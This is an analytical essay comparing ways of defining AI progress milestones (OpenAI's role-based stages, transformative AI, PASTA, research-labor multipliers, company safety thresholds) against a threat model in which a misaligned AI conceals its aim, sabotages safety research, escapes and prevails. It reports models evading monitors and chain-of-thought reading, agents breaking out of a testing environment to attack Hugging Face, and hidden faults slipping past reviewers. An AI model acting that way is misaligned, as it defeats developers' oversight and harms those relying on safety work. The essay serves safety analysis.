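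### What a job title includes

A job title combines rough expectations about skill, persistence, permissions and trust. A human intern, for example, is expected to have a beginner's skill and to be able to persist with an assignment for some days. The company lets them use some of its systems and trusts them to work, but checks the results.

Only skill and persistence are capabilities. Permission is an affordance. Trust is a judgment other people make, and it should depend on propensity as well as ability, since a brilliant employee who steals is not trustworthy. In a human career all four usually grow together, because employers promote people gradually as they prove themselves, but an AI can have much more of one than of another. Very few human interns could help to solve a mathematics problem that had been open for decades, but according to Constantin, Patwardhan said OpenAI's models had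 helped to solve more than 100 such problems.

A model's title can therefore change when the model does not. A cautious company might keep an extremely capable model in the role of an intern by refusing it passwords and checking all its work, while a careless one could make a mediocre model an "agent" by giving it a credit card and leaving it unsupervised. Anyone who used the title to measure capability would underestimate the first model and overestimate the second.

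### Roles in the four-step example

In the earlier example, a misaligned AI working for its developer hides its aim, sabotages safety research, spreads to outside computers and overcomes attempts to stop it. The job titles fit some of these steps much better than others.

Levels named after roles are a poor measure of an AI's ability to conceal what it is doing. None of OpenAI's five stages mentions recognizing a test or evading a monitor, and an AI could become good at both without a change of title. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published the day OpenAI announced its "intern", the company's chief scientist warned that it can rely on this less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. The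 "intern" was therefore becoming harder to monitor, even though its title still implied close supervision.

The titles are most useful for assessing the risk of sabotage. An AI can only sabotage research it takes part in, and "research intern" implies that it has both the skill and the access to take part. It doesn't have to be an innovator. An AI that checks training runs, which OpenAI's agents do comparatively well, would be well placed to let a fault through. Whether the fault survives depends on how carefully people review the work, and the title gives only a rough indication of that.

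The third stage covers the persistence an AI would need to spread, but not the hacking. Kahn reported that in the summer of 2026, weeks before OpenAI announced its intern, a swarm of the company's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents did not replicate themselves, and Pachocki notes that they kept to one limit, which was not to manipulate people to get in. Still, the attack involved much of the skill that spreading requires. A safety team that waited for the "researcher" before preparing for a breakout would have started too late.

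Prevailing is closest to the fifth stage, but organizations range from two-person bakeries to armies, and an AI that could run a whole bakery would still not be able to resist a government that wanted to switch it off. Altman told Axios (2026) that with the GPT-6 Astra model "you can start and run a small business effectively", but he was talking about a person with AI employees, which is much less than an AI that does all the work.

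### Why the stages need not come in order

The numbered stages imply an order, which is partly right. Agents became much more useful after reasoning models appeared, as Altman had predicted. But people built agents before models could reason reliably. In 2023, more than a year before OpenAI's executives placed the company at the first stage, open-source programs such as Auto-GPT ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop and let it act on the web, where it often got stuck or strayed from the task.

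The later stages are out of order too. Systems that help solve decades-old mathematics problems are innovators by OpenAI's one-line definition and, in mathematics, perhaps by Bloomberg's stricter description as well. Yet they arrived alongside an "intern" that failed many tasks of a few hours. This is partly because, as Pachocki explains, current training improves abilities faster when they are easy to measure. It is easier to check whether a proof is right than whether someone chose a good research direction, which may take years to find out.

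Humans don't always follow this order either. Plenty of people without doctorates run grocery stores and taxi companies, and most successful organizations never invent anything. An AI might learn to run a routine business before it could invent, or the reverse, so it is risky to assume that an AI which has not reached the fourth stage lacks everything associated with the fifth. An AI can also reach a stage in one field and not in others. "We have reached Innovators" doesn't specify whether the AI can innovate in cyberattack, in biology or only in algebra, and a threat model needs that detail.

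### Superintelligence under a human-level label

Another objection is that the top stages already describe superintelligence, even though people present the scale as measuring progress toward human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains. No single human can do the work of a large company, so an AI that could would far exceed any individual, even if each of its parts were no cleverer than an ordinary employee. The objection also applies to lower stages, because a system that solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate will probably do so much faster and in dozens of subjects.

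OpenAI could answer that it means AI only as capable as human organizations. That is a fair reading of a one-line definition, and it answers the objection for the bakery, but not for an AI that could replace a large technology company. Someone who hears "human-level" will probably picture a colleague and plan for a system that a few attentive managers could restrain. The real system might produce as much research as thousands of people, which is closer to what an AI would need to prevail.

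### A country of geniuses

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a role description that avoids some of this vagueness. He sums up what he calls "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each genius is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics. It can use every interface available to a person who works remotely, and can spend hours, days or weeks on a task without supervision. Amodei estimates that the computers used to train the model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies could work separately or together.

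This is much more informative than "Organizations" because it gives figures. One million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, ignoring time spent waiting for experiments or for one another. Amodei also lists the geniuses' access separately from their intelligence, so a reader can ask what would change if they had no internet connection. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he imagines a country of 50 million such geniuses and asks what a national security adviser should fear. His first worry is that the country might have hostile aims of its own.

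An AI that fit this description and had the aim would come much closer to being able to carry out all four steps than an AI at any of OpenAI's stages. The description is less useful as a warning, because "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is as hard to test as "human-level problem-solving", and the number of copies depends on how many chips the company owns. The level is also far above what some of the steps require. As Pachocki writes, AI can be very dangerous without matching every human ability, because it only has to surpass enough of them.

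### What role names are good for

A great advantage of role names is that outsiders understand them. A legislator may not know how skilled a programmer at the 90th percentile is, but knows that an intern should not approve their own work. OpenAI's targets drew wide press coverage partly because most people can picture the difference between an intern and a researcher.

Levels named after roles also draw attention to changes in oversight, which tests of skill tend to miss. People can check what a chatbot writes before acting on it, but an agent may have acted before anyone looks. OpenAI says that people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. An outside auditor could use approval records and access permissions to check who makes each of these decisions, without settling how intelligent the AI is.

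The move from intern to researcher would matter for the sabotage step even if the model's skill stayed the same. An intern with a hidden aim has to plant faults in assigned work, where a reviewer might find them. A researcher who chooses the questions could avoid the dangerous ones, leaving no faulty code for a reviewer to find.

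## Milestones defined by effects on the world

Some milestones classify an AI by how much it changes the world rather than by the job people give it, and don't specify which abilities it needs. The best known is transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. OpenAI's official definition of AGI is similar because it refers to economic value.

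### Transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a charitable funder that was about to make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky wanted to know how large AI's impact could be in the most extreme case. The largest developments he could find in history were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as either of them.

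This leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI meets it by passing any one of three tests.

1. AI systems can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that eventually gets most of the credit for such a transition.
2. AI systems can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
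3. A technology centered on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The first two tests mostly measure ability, since an AI can pass them even if people keep doing the work, while the third measures only effects. The first also depends on which technology people will eventually credit, which nobody can know in advance.

Karnofsky chose a term that is neutral about the form AI takes. A transformative system doesn't have to be conscious or resemble a human mind, and it can lack many human abilities. One of his examples is an AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and thereby speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. It might be very bad at everything else and so fail most definitions of AGI. This neutrality suits a funder comparing causes, because what matters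 to the funder is how many people AI will affect and how deeply.

### How large a change?

The comparison with the industrial revolution is imprecise, but Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put a number on it. Growth in the world economy rose about tenfold over the industrial revolution, from around 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to around 1 percent after 1850. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Cotra used the term to mean a similar jump today, from 2 or 3 percent a year to between 20 and 30 percent. At that rate the world economy would double in four years or less, compared with more than 23 years at 3 percent.

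The same history supports a much lower bar. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their AI Snake Oil essay that growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3 percent a year and was remarkable because it continued for decades. Someone who judges AI by the growth rate, rather than by how much that rate has risen, could call it transformative even if growth were a small fraction of Cotra's figure.

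It is also unclear what a growth milestone should measure. The economist Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, notes that economists designed measures such as gross domestic product from a human-centered perspective. This matters for threat models of misaligned AI because, if an AI took over and built factories for its own purposes, it is not obvious that their output should count as growth.

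*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides transformative AI into three degrees. All three require "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The degrees differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

| Degree | Change | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
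|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | AI surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Automated decision-making, computers that people control by talking |
| Radically transformative | Change large enough to transform measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

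Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to the third degree, so a writer who uses "transformative" without explanation could mean anything from a new weapon to a new kind of civilization. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each degree by AI's potential to cause the change, since nobody can be sure in advance that it will. They also warn that the degrees need not arrive in order, so radical change could come without any smaller change beforehand to signal it.

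No single technology clearly caused the industrial revolution, and after two centuries historians still disagree about how much the steam engine contributed. A safety team is therefore unlikely to be able to determine which AI system is responsible for a transition that has only just begun.

### The economic wording of OpenAI's charter

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Outperform" could mean that the systems would do better in a fair test or that they actually do better in real jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor take the second reading and argue in AI Snake Oil that the definition describes the state of the world rather than an AI system. Their example is medical research, which includes running large experiments on people, something they think society should not let an AI do by itself. An AI therefore could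 not fully replace a medical researcher, however capable it was.

The work that counts as valuable also changes. As AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheaper, and people move to work that AI can't yet do. An AI could therefore automate most of today's work and still not meet the definition, because by then most of the economy's value would come from other work. Karnofsky's second test avoids this problem by referring to jobs as they were in 2016.

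Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that definitions like OpenAI's reduce complicated social and scientific questions to economic measures. The market value of a skill is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Much paid work, such as nursing and construction, is physical, and an AI that can do none of it could still sabotage research.

The wording has practical consequences because OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If AGI means AI that has already displaced people across the economy, the promise might not apply until long after the other project had built something dangerous. AGI has also had a role in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026)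 reported that new principles Sam Altman published that April focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

### Why effects make poor prerequisites

Effects usually come later than the abilities that cause them, and sometimes they never come. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other experts to imagine rapid AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than humans, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, and automated researchers do years of work in months or days. The economists still forecast US economic growth of only about 3.5 percent a year. If they are right, an AI that could do most of what humans do would fall far short of Cotra's threshold.

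They may be wrong. Karger and colleagues also cite work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds that growth would become explosive by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labor. Disagreement this large is a problem for anyone who uses growth as a reference point. When Karger and colleagues analyzed why experts' long-run economic forecasts differed, they found that most of the disagreement was about the effects of highly capable AI, not how fast AI would progress, so two people can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is transformative.

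An AI can also have the effect without the abilities that the threat model requires. Suppose a government uses AI to read every message its citizens send, and crushes dissent so thoroughly that nobody can ever remove the government from power. The change might be large enough to pass Karnofsky's third test. But the software could be a collection of simple classifiers that cannot recognize when they are being tested, write code or pursue a plan. The danger comes from the government, so precautions against a misaligned AI would not reduce it.

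Defining a level by its effects also risks circular reasoning. A takeover by a misaligned AI would be at least as significant as the industrial revolution, so any AI that carried one out would be transformative by definition. Transformative AI is therefore a necessary level for the four-step example, but only trivially. A threat model that begins "suppose that someone builds transformative AI" may be circular, because its premise already includes AI powerful enough to remake the world. The premise also doesn't specify which abilities make this possible, so developers don't know what to test for.

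### One model in two economies

The label can depend heavily on adoption. Suppose a company builds a model that would triple a country's output if everyone used it wherever it was profitable, and sells it in two countries whose economies would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year. If adoption proceeds smoothly over T years, output is multiplied each year by 1.02 × 3^(1/T).

In the first country, adoption takes five years because firms reorganize quickly, the law permits most uses, and there are plenty of chips to run the model. In the second, it takes 40 years because of licensing rules, cautious managers and a shortage of chips. Inside the company, the model makes 20,000 changes a month to research software. It has a hidden aim and plants a fault in one of every 5,000 changes, and reviewers catch half of the faults.

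| | Fast country | Slow country |
|---|---|---|
| Time to full adoption | 5 years | 40 years |
| Annual growth during adoption | About 27 percent | About 5 percent |
| Transformative, at a threshold of 20 percent? | Yes | No |
| Undetected faults per month inside the developer | 2 | 2 |

The same model is transformative in one country but not the other, and the dividing line is an adoption time of just under seven years. The sabotage risk doesn't depend on that line. If the second country relaxed its licensing rules, the model might become transformative there with the same abilities and the same number of faults.

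The growth data would also come too late. Suppose the company uses the model for six months before selling it, and statisticians then need a year of data to measure growth. Even in the fast country, 36 undetected faults would have accumulated before anyone could confirm that the model was transformative.

Cotra's version of the definition partly avoids this problem. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described her proxy as a single trained model that would bring about the transition if people deployed many copies of it everywhere. The model in the example would then count as transformative in both countries, but people in the slow country couldn't confirm this by observation. They would have to predict the effects of full adoption, which the experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues could not agree on.

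Adoption does matter for some steps of a threat model. In the fast country, an escaped model would find more data centers to run on and more software-controlled factories, so it would be more likely to spread and prevail. But those are affordances, which a safety team can track separately.

### From effect to ability: PASTA

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (August 2021) focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It could be one system or many specialized ones, such as a system that writes papers, another that checks them for errors, and a "manager" that assigns the work. He thought that something this narrow would be enough for an enormous transformation, and he hoped that focusing on it would avoid some of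 the baggage of debates about AGI.

Karnofsky also explained how PASTA could speed up innovation. Computers already help with innovation, but the number of human researchers limits it, and that number grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would produce more ideas. He then described how such systems could become misaligned if developers trained them largely by trial and error, rewarding good results without knowing what aims the systems had learned. For example, a system rewarded for advances that also gave it control over more electricity might learn to seek the electricity itself. The developers might not notice this aim until the system was powerful.

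PASTA is a much better capability prerequisite than transformative AI. It resembles the first of the 2016 tests, but applying it no longer requires waiting to see which technology is credited with a revolution. A developer could test for much of it before release by checking which parts of a research project still need a person.

The definition is still somewhat vague because it doesn't specify how large the speedup must be. The word "all" is also strict. A system that could do everything in drug research except handle laboratory animals would not be PASTA, but it might be more than capable of planting faults in a monitoring tool. PASTA covers the skills needed for sabotage much better than those needed for concealment. Karnofsky suggests that such systems might try to fool people, but an AI could in principle automate science without being any good at deception. Levels based only on automating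 AI research are narrower still.

### How wording changes a forecast

The wording of a milestone can greatly affect survey forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. A smaller group estimated when the same would be true of every occupation, which the survey called "full automation of labor", and their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

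The questionnaire ruled out slow adoption as an explanation for the second group's later date. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and both told respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a juror. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

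An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, which also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, but they note that only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the second had just considered when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons and other workers. Perhaps some respondents also pictured real workplaces despite the instruction, as the later review did.

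Even the form of the question changed the forecasts. For the question about tasks, people who chose a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while people who chose a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that these forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but they show the risk of comparing dates for milestones with different wording.

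A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covered both effects and abilities. On average, experts answering in April and May gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, another 24 percent to that of agriculture, and 11 percent to that of the rise of humans. The ability question defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it happened.

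These answers suggest that the experts thought AI could have an enormous impact before it met this definition of AGI. They gave a 35 percent chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, but their answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. That is their 80 percent multiplied by the 25 percent chance that AGI would come by then if it came at all. (The comparison is rough, because it mixes averages with medians.) This fits Karnofsky's view that AI could transform the world without matching every human ability.

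The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI also requires the AI to be commercially available, a condition unrelated to ability. A model that met every other requirement would not count as AGI if its developer kept it for its own use.

### Diffusion and danger inside a laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that impact is what matters, and conclude that AGI is not a milestone. In AI Snake Oil, they contrast it with the atomic bomb. A nuclear explosion was unmistakable proof that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed the world at once. They expect AGI to bring neither unmistakable proof nor immediate change. Businesses must first build useful products, retrain workers and reorganize, and governments must adapt the law. This diffusion took decades with electricity and computers.

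Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misalignment, which distinguishes an AI's capability from its power to change the world. People control that power through the access and permissions they give the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate supervision, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons. If they are right, there is no level of capability at which humans can no longer stay in control.

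The argument about diffusion is persuasive as an account of the economy, and it supports much of the case against effect-based milestones. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual impacts would not imply that AI is continuous with past technologies. A more direct reply for threat models is that a misaligned AI inside its developer doesn't need diffusion to do harm. It can sabotage research as soon as the company's own staff start using it, before it has any customers.

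*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would deploy their most advanced AI systems internally first, and described how this could lead to loss of control. A follow-up, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), reports that leading companies now acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents internally at any given time. It also describes the first real incidents of "bounded" loss of control, a category between minor deviations and complete loss of control. These incidents involved all the leading AI companies, and each incident began with internal deployment. They are good evidence that AI can get out of control without first transforming the economy, but much weaker evidence that it could then defeat a serious attempt to stop it.

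Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company still chooses how much power its AI has inside the laboratory, since it decides which passwords and permissions its agents get. That is true, and a good reason to limit both. But the incentives Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are probably weaker there. Customers can leave or complain when a product misbehaves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that public scrutiny also provides at least some accountability for released systems, but outsiders can't scrutinize a system they don't know about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that companies may increasingly hold back their best systems to gain an advantage over competitors. We would then learn even less from the economy about what the most capable AI can do.

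Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for AI that improves itself. They doubt that it will lead to runaway progress, but admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, because either AGI or the danger could arrive without the other. Economic growth statistics would not provide early warning either, since a company could automate most of its own research while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

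## Levels defined by the automation of AI research

Levels based on AI research measure how much an AI contributes to building better AI. A company can observe this contribution long before the wider economy changes. Greenblatt rates an AI by how much it multiplies the labor of a company's researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, uses a series of milestones at which AI replaces increasing shares of the research staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have written thresholds of this kind into their safety policies.

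### Greenblatt's labor multiplier

In December 2024, Greenblatt defined an AI as accelerating research labor Y times if it helps an AI company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees run Y times faster would. Employees running three times faster would get through three days of thinking, coding and discussion in one day, but their experiments would take as long as before because the computers would be no faster.

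The multiplier applies to a company that can spend as much on running its AI helpers as on salaries and has had a reasonable time, such as six months, to fit the AI into its work. Its staff use the AI widely. They are compared with staff who have only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, the multiplier doesn't fall when everyone's software improves, as a percentile on Google DeepMind's grid can. Greenblatt leaves out research on computer hardware for simplicity.

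He uses four levels. The descriptions below are his rough guesses about what AI at each level would be like, not definitions.

| Level | How capable the AI would seem | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | Like a weak junior engineer at Google, but very knowledgeable, fast and persistent, with occasional really stupid mistakes | About 1.6 times |
| 10x AI | Like a median engineer at a top AI company, but still somewhat less reliable | About 3.2 times |
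| TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) | Like a top human expert, and better than the experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Very unclear, perhaps 15 times |
| Very generally superhuman AI | Far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Too hard to predict |

TED-AI also has to meet conditions on cost and speed. Greenblatt guesses that it might accelerate research labor more than 30-fold, but he finds the multiplier less useful once human labor is obsolete, partly because it is so hard to say what such systems would be like. He later wished he had included a level for AI that can fully automate AI research. He would probably place it below TED-AI, because an AI might replace every AI researcher and still be worse than people at something like vision.

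### From faster labor to faster progress

Greenblatt assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from better software, which research labor can speed up. The other three fifths, which includes growth in computing hardware, continues at its old rate. If L is the labor multiplier and b is the share of the extra labor that is wasted because researchers are waiting for computers, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

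P = 0.4 × (1 + (L − 1)(1 − b)) + 0.6.

For a 3x AI, L − 1 is 2. Greenblatt thinks b is probably about 25 percent at this level, so software progress becomes 2 × 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 times as fast, and P = 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6. With no bottleneck, P would be 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 = 1.8.

The same 25 percent would give 3.7 for a 10x AI, but Greenblatt's estimate is 3.2, which implies a b of nearly 40 percent. He expects the bottleneck to tighten as labor grows, much as income tax takes a larger share of the last dollars earned than of the first. He also suggests a simpler rule, taking the square root of the labor multiplier, by which a 3x AI would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.3 and a 10x AI by only 1.9.

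He counts labor because of this uncertainty. People who agree about what a 10x AI can do could still put its effect on progress anywhere from 1.9 to 4.6 times. For many questions about misalignment, such as whether a monitoring tool would catch the AI planting a fault, the AI's ability matters much more than the company's supply of chips. But anyone worried about how soon a far more capable system will arrive needs to know P, and so has to estimate the bottleneck.

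The labor multiplier is also hard to measure. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its agents now do three days' work for every one its researchers do. The multiplier depends on how valuable that work is, so this does not necessarily describe a 3x AI. If the agents' work were as valuable as the researchers' own, the company would get four days' work for every day a researcher worked, a multiplier of 4. Suppose instead that research needs equal amounts of coding and judgment, and that agents can only code. A researcher who no longer has to code can spend the whole day on judgment, twice as much as before, which requires one day of coding. The agents' other two days go to work the company could have done without, so the multiplier is not much above 2.

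Researchers' own estimates don't settle the question either. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic researchers claimed productivity gains of more than 100 percent. But it also cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them.

### The AI Futures milestones

*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) mostly avoids the term AGI and uses more precise milestones. It forecasts how quickly AI will automate AI research and what will happen next, so each milestone needs a definition that can be used in a calculation.

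| Milestone | Short definition | How the model makes it precise |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replaces a leading AI project's whole coding staff | With 5 percent of the project's computing power, does as much as its human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Makes all the project's human researchers obsolete | Also chooses and interprets experiments as well as if every researcher were as skilled as the best one, with 1 percent of the computing power |
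| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Is far better than the best researcher | The gap between it and the best researcher is twice the gap between the best and the median |
| TED-AI | Is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could fully automate 95 percent of US remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The gap between it and the best humans is twice the gap between the best and the median professional |

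TED-AI has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once with half of the computing power available for AI in the United States. It doesn't have to do all of them at once, since there may not be enough chips.

The gaps between humans are meant to put a number on "far better". For the Superintelligent AI Researcher, the model measures skill in standard deviations above the median researcher at the project, and the AI must be three times as far above the median as the best researcher. In a project with 1,000 researchers, the best is roughly at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI would have to be 9.3 standard deviations above it, a level that about one researcher in 100 billion billion would reach. To picture this level, the AI Futures Project suggests imagining a search through the researchers of many parallel Earths.

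A definition like this is clear enough to calculate with, but nobody could test an AI against it. It also depends on the size of the project. With 100 researchers, the best would be at about 2.3 standard deviations and the AI would only have to reach 7, a level that about one researcher in 700 billion would reach. For ASI, the AI Futures Project avoids this by defining the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, if all of them had trained for the profession.

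The two lower milestones are the most useful for threat models because a company can observe whether it still needs coders or researchers, although it may keep them for other reasons.

### Coding and research taste

To progress from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI has to acquire research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. An AI that codes very well but lacks research taste can speed up a company's experiments but can't help it choose the right ones.

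*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in reporting on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It distinguishes the tasks of research engineers, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting surprising results and deciding which projects get computing power. The report found that AI was most useful for engineering tasks, especially coding.

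Research taste matters more as AI makes coding easier. Every experiment uses computing power, so once AI can write code for more experiments than the company can run, more coding adds little. Better taste still helps, because the company learns more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project therefore expects that if AI improvement becomes self-reinforcing, the main cause will be better taste.

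A fast takeoff, in which AI becomes far more capable within months or a few years, depends mainly on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months. If each takes 20 percent longer instead, five doublings take nearly four years. When the AI Futures Project considered improvements in taste alone, its median case was the slower one, but doublings got faster in 38 percent of its simulations. In practice, growth in computing power would speed up progress in both cases.

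### Evidence about research taste

AI may already have some research taste. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. But the predictions were checked against measured results, so the experiment is weaker evidence about research whose results are hard to measure.

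An AI also needs less taste when results are easy to measure and experiments need little compute, because it can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. It can't do that when it has to choose an experiment that will occupy thousands of chips for a month, or when nobody can easily tell whether a result is good. An AI might therefore be able to replace researchers in some areas well before it can in others.

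Chan and colleagues point out that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if an AI hides its misbehavior. A company might then have something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher for capabilities research while still depending on people to judge whether its models are safe. Neither Greenblatt's multiplier nor the AI Futures milestones would show this difference, because they measure the labor that goes into making AI more powerful.

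### Training data that people could not produce

A reader asked Greenblatt about AI-made training data, with reasoning models in mind. If a company could not have built reasoning models without help from earlier models, even with employees who worked twice as fast, then a fairly weak model such as GPT-4.1 may already have more than doubled research labor.

Greenblatt counts only work that employees do or would typically do, which excludes most automated training, but some cases are still hard to count. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Building such environments is ordinary engineering work, so some of this should count. But counting it as the human labor needed to build a thousand environments would be misleading, because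 without AI the company would have made a few dozen and spent its engineers' time on something else.

Greenblatt also offered a narrower measure, in which AI accelerates research engineering X times if it is as useful as making research engineers X times more productive. Companies could in principle test this with trials that compare engineers working with and without AI. He considers this measure more straightforward in the short term but less meaningful in the long term, when the concern is AI that also does the scientists' work.

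A commenter suggested an either-or rule to address worries that a narrow definition could miss an AI that drives rapid progress in some unusual way. An AI would reach the level if it doubled the labor that people would typically do, or if overall AI progress became more than 1.5 times as fast. The second condition covers the unusual cases, but it again depends on computing power.

### How companies word their thresholds

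The companies' current thresholds have a similar either-or form. Each describes AI that can replace researchers and, separately, AI progress that has sped up.

| Policy | Replacing researchers | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | Could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research |
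| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "Critical" level | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Google has used the AI to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than its historical rate |

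OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, for a model that helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still includes an assessment of this level.

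The wording leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Google's policy doesn't specify how much faster "substantially" means, and "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for a "superhuman research-scientist". Anthropic's wording is the most precise, but when the company concluded in February 2026 that the risk from its models automating research was very low, METR did not think it had adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

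In a note on its April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold meant doubled progress in AI capabilities, though some people could have read it as doubled productivity of researchers. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, which is a ninefold effective increase. At double the rate, two such years of progress would happen in one, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

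Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' speed would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, assuming the 25 percent bottleneck. The table below lists how much faster labor would have to be, under the same formula, to meet each company's speed threshold.

| Computing bottleneck | To double progress (Anthropic) | To make progress five times as fast (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5x labor | 11x labor |
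| 25 percent | 4.3x labor | 14x labor |
| 50 percent | 6x labor | 21x labor |

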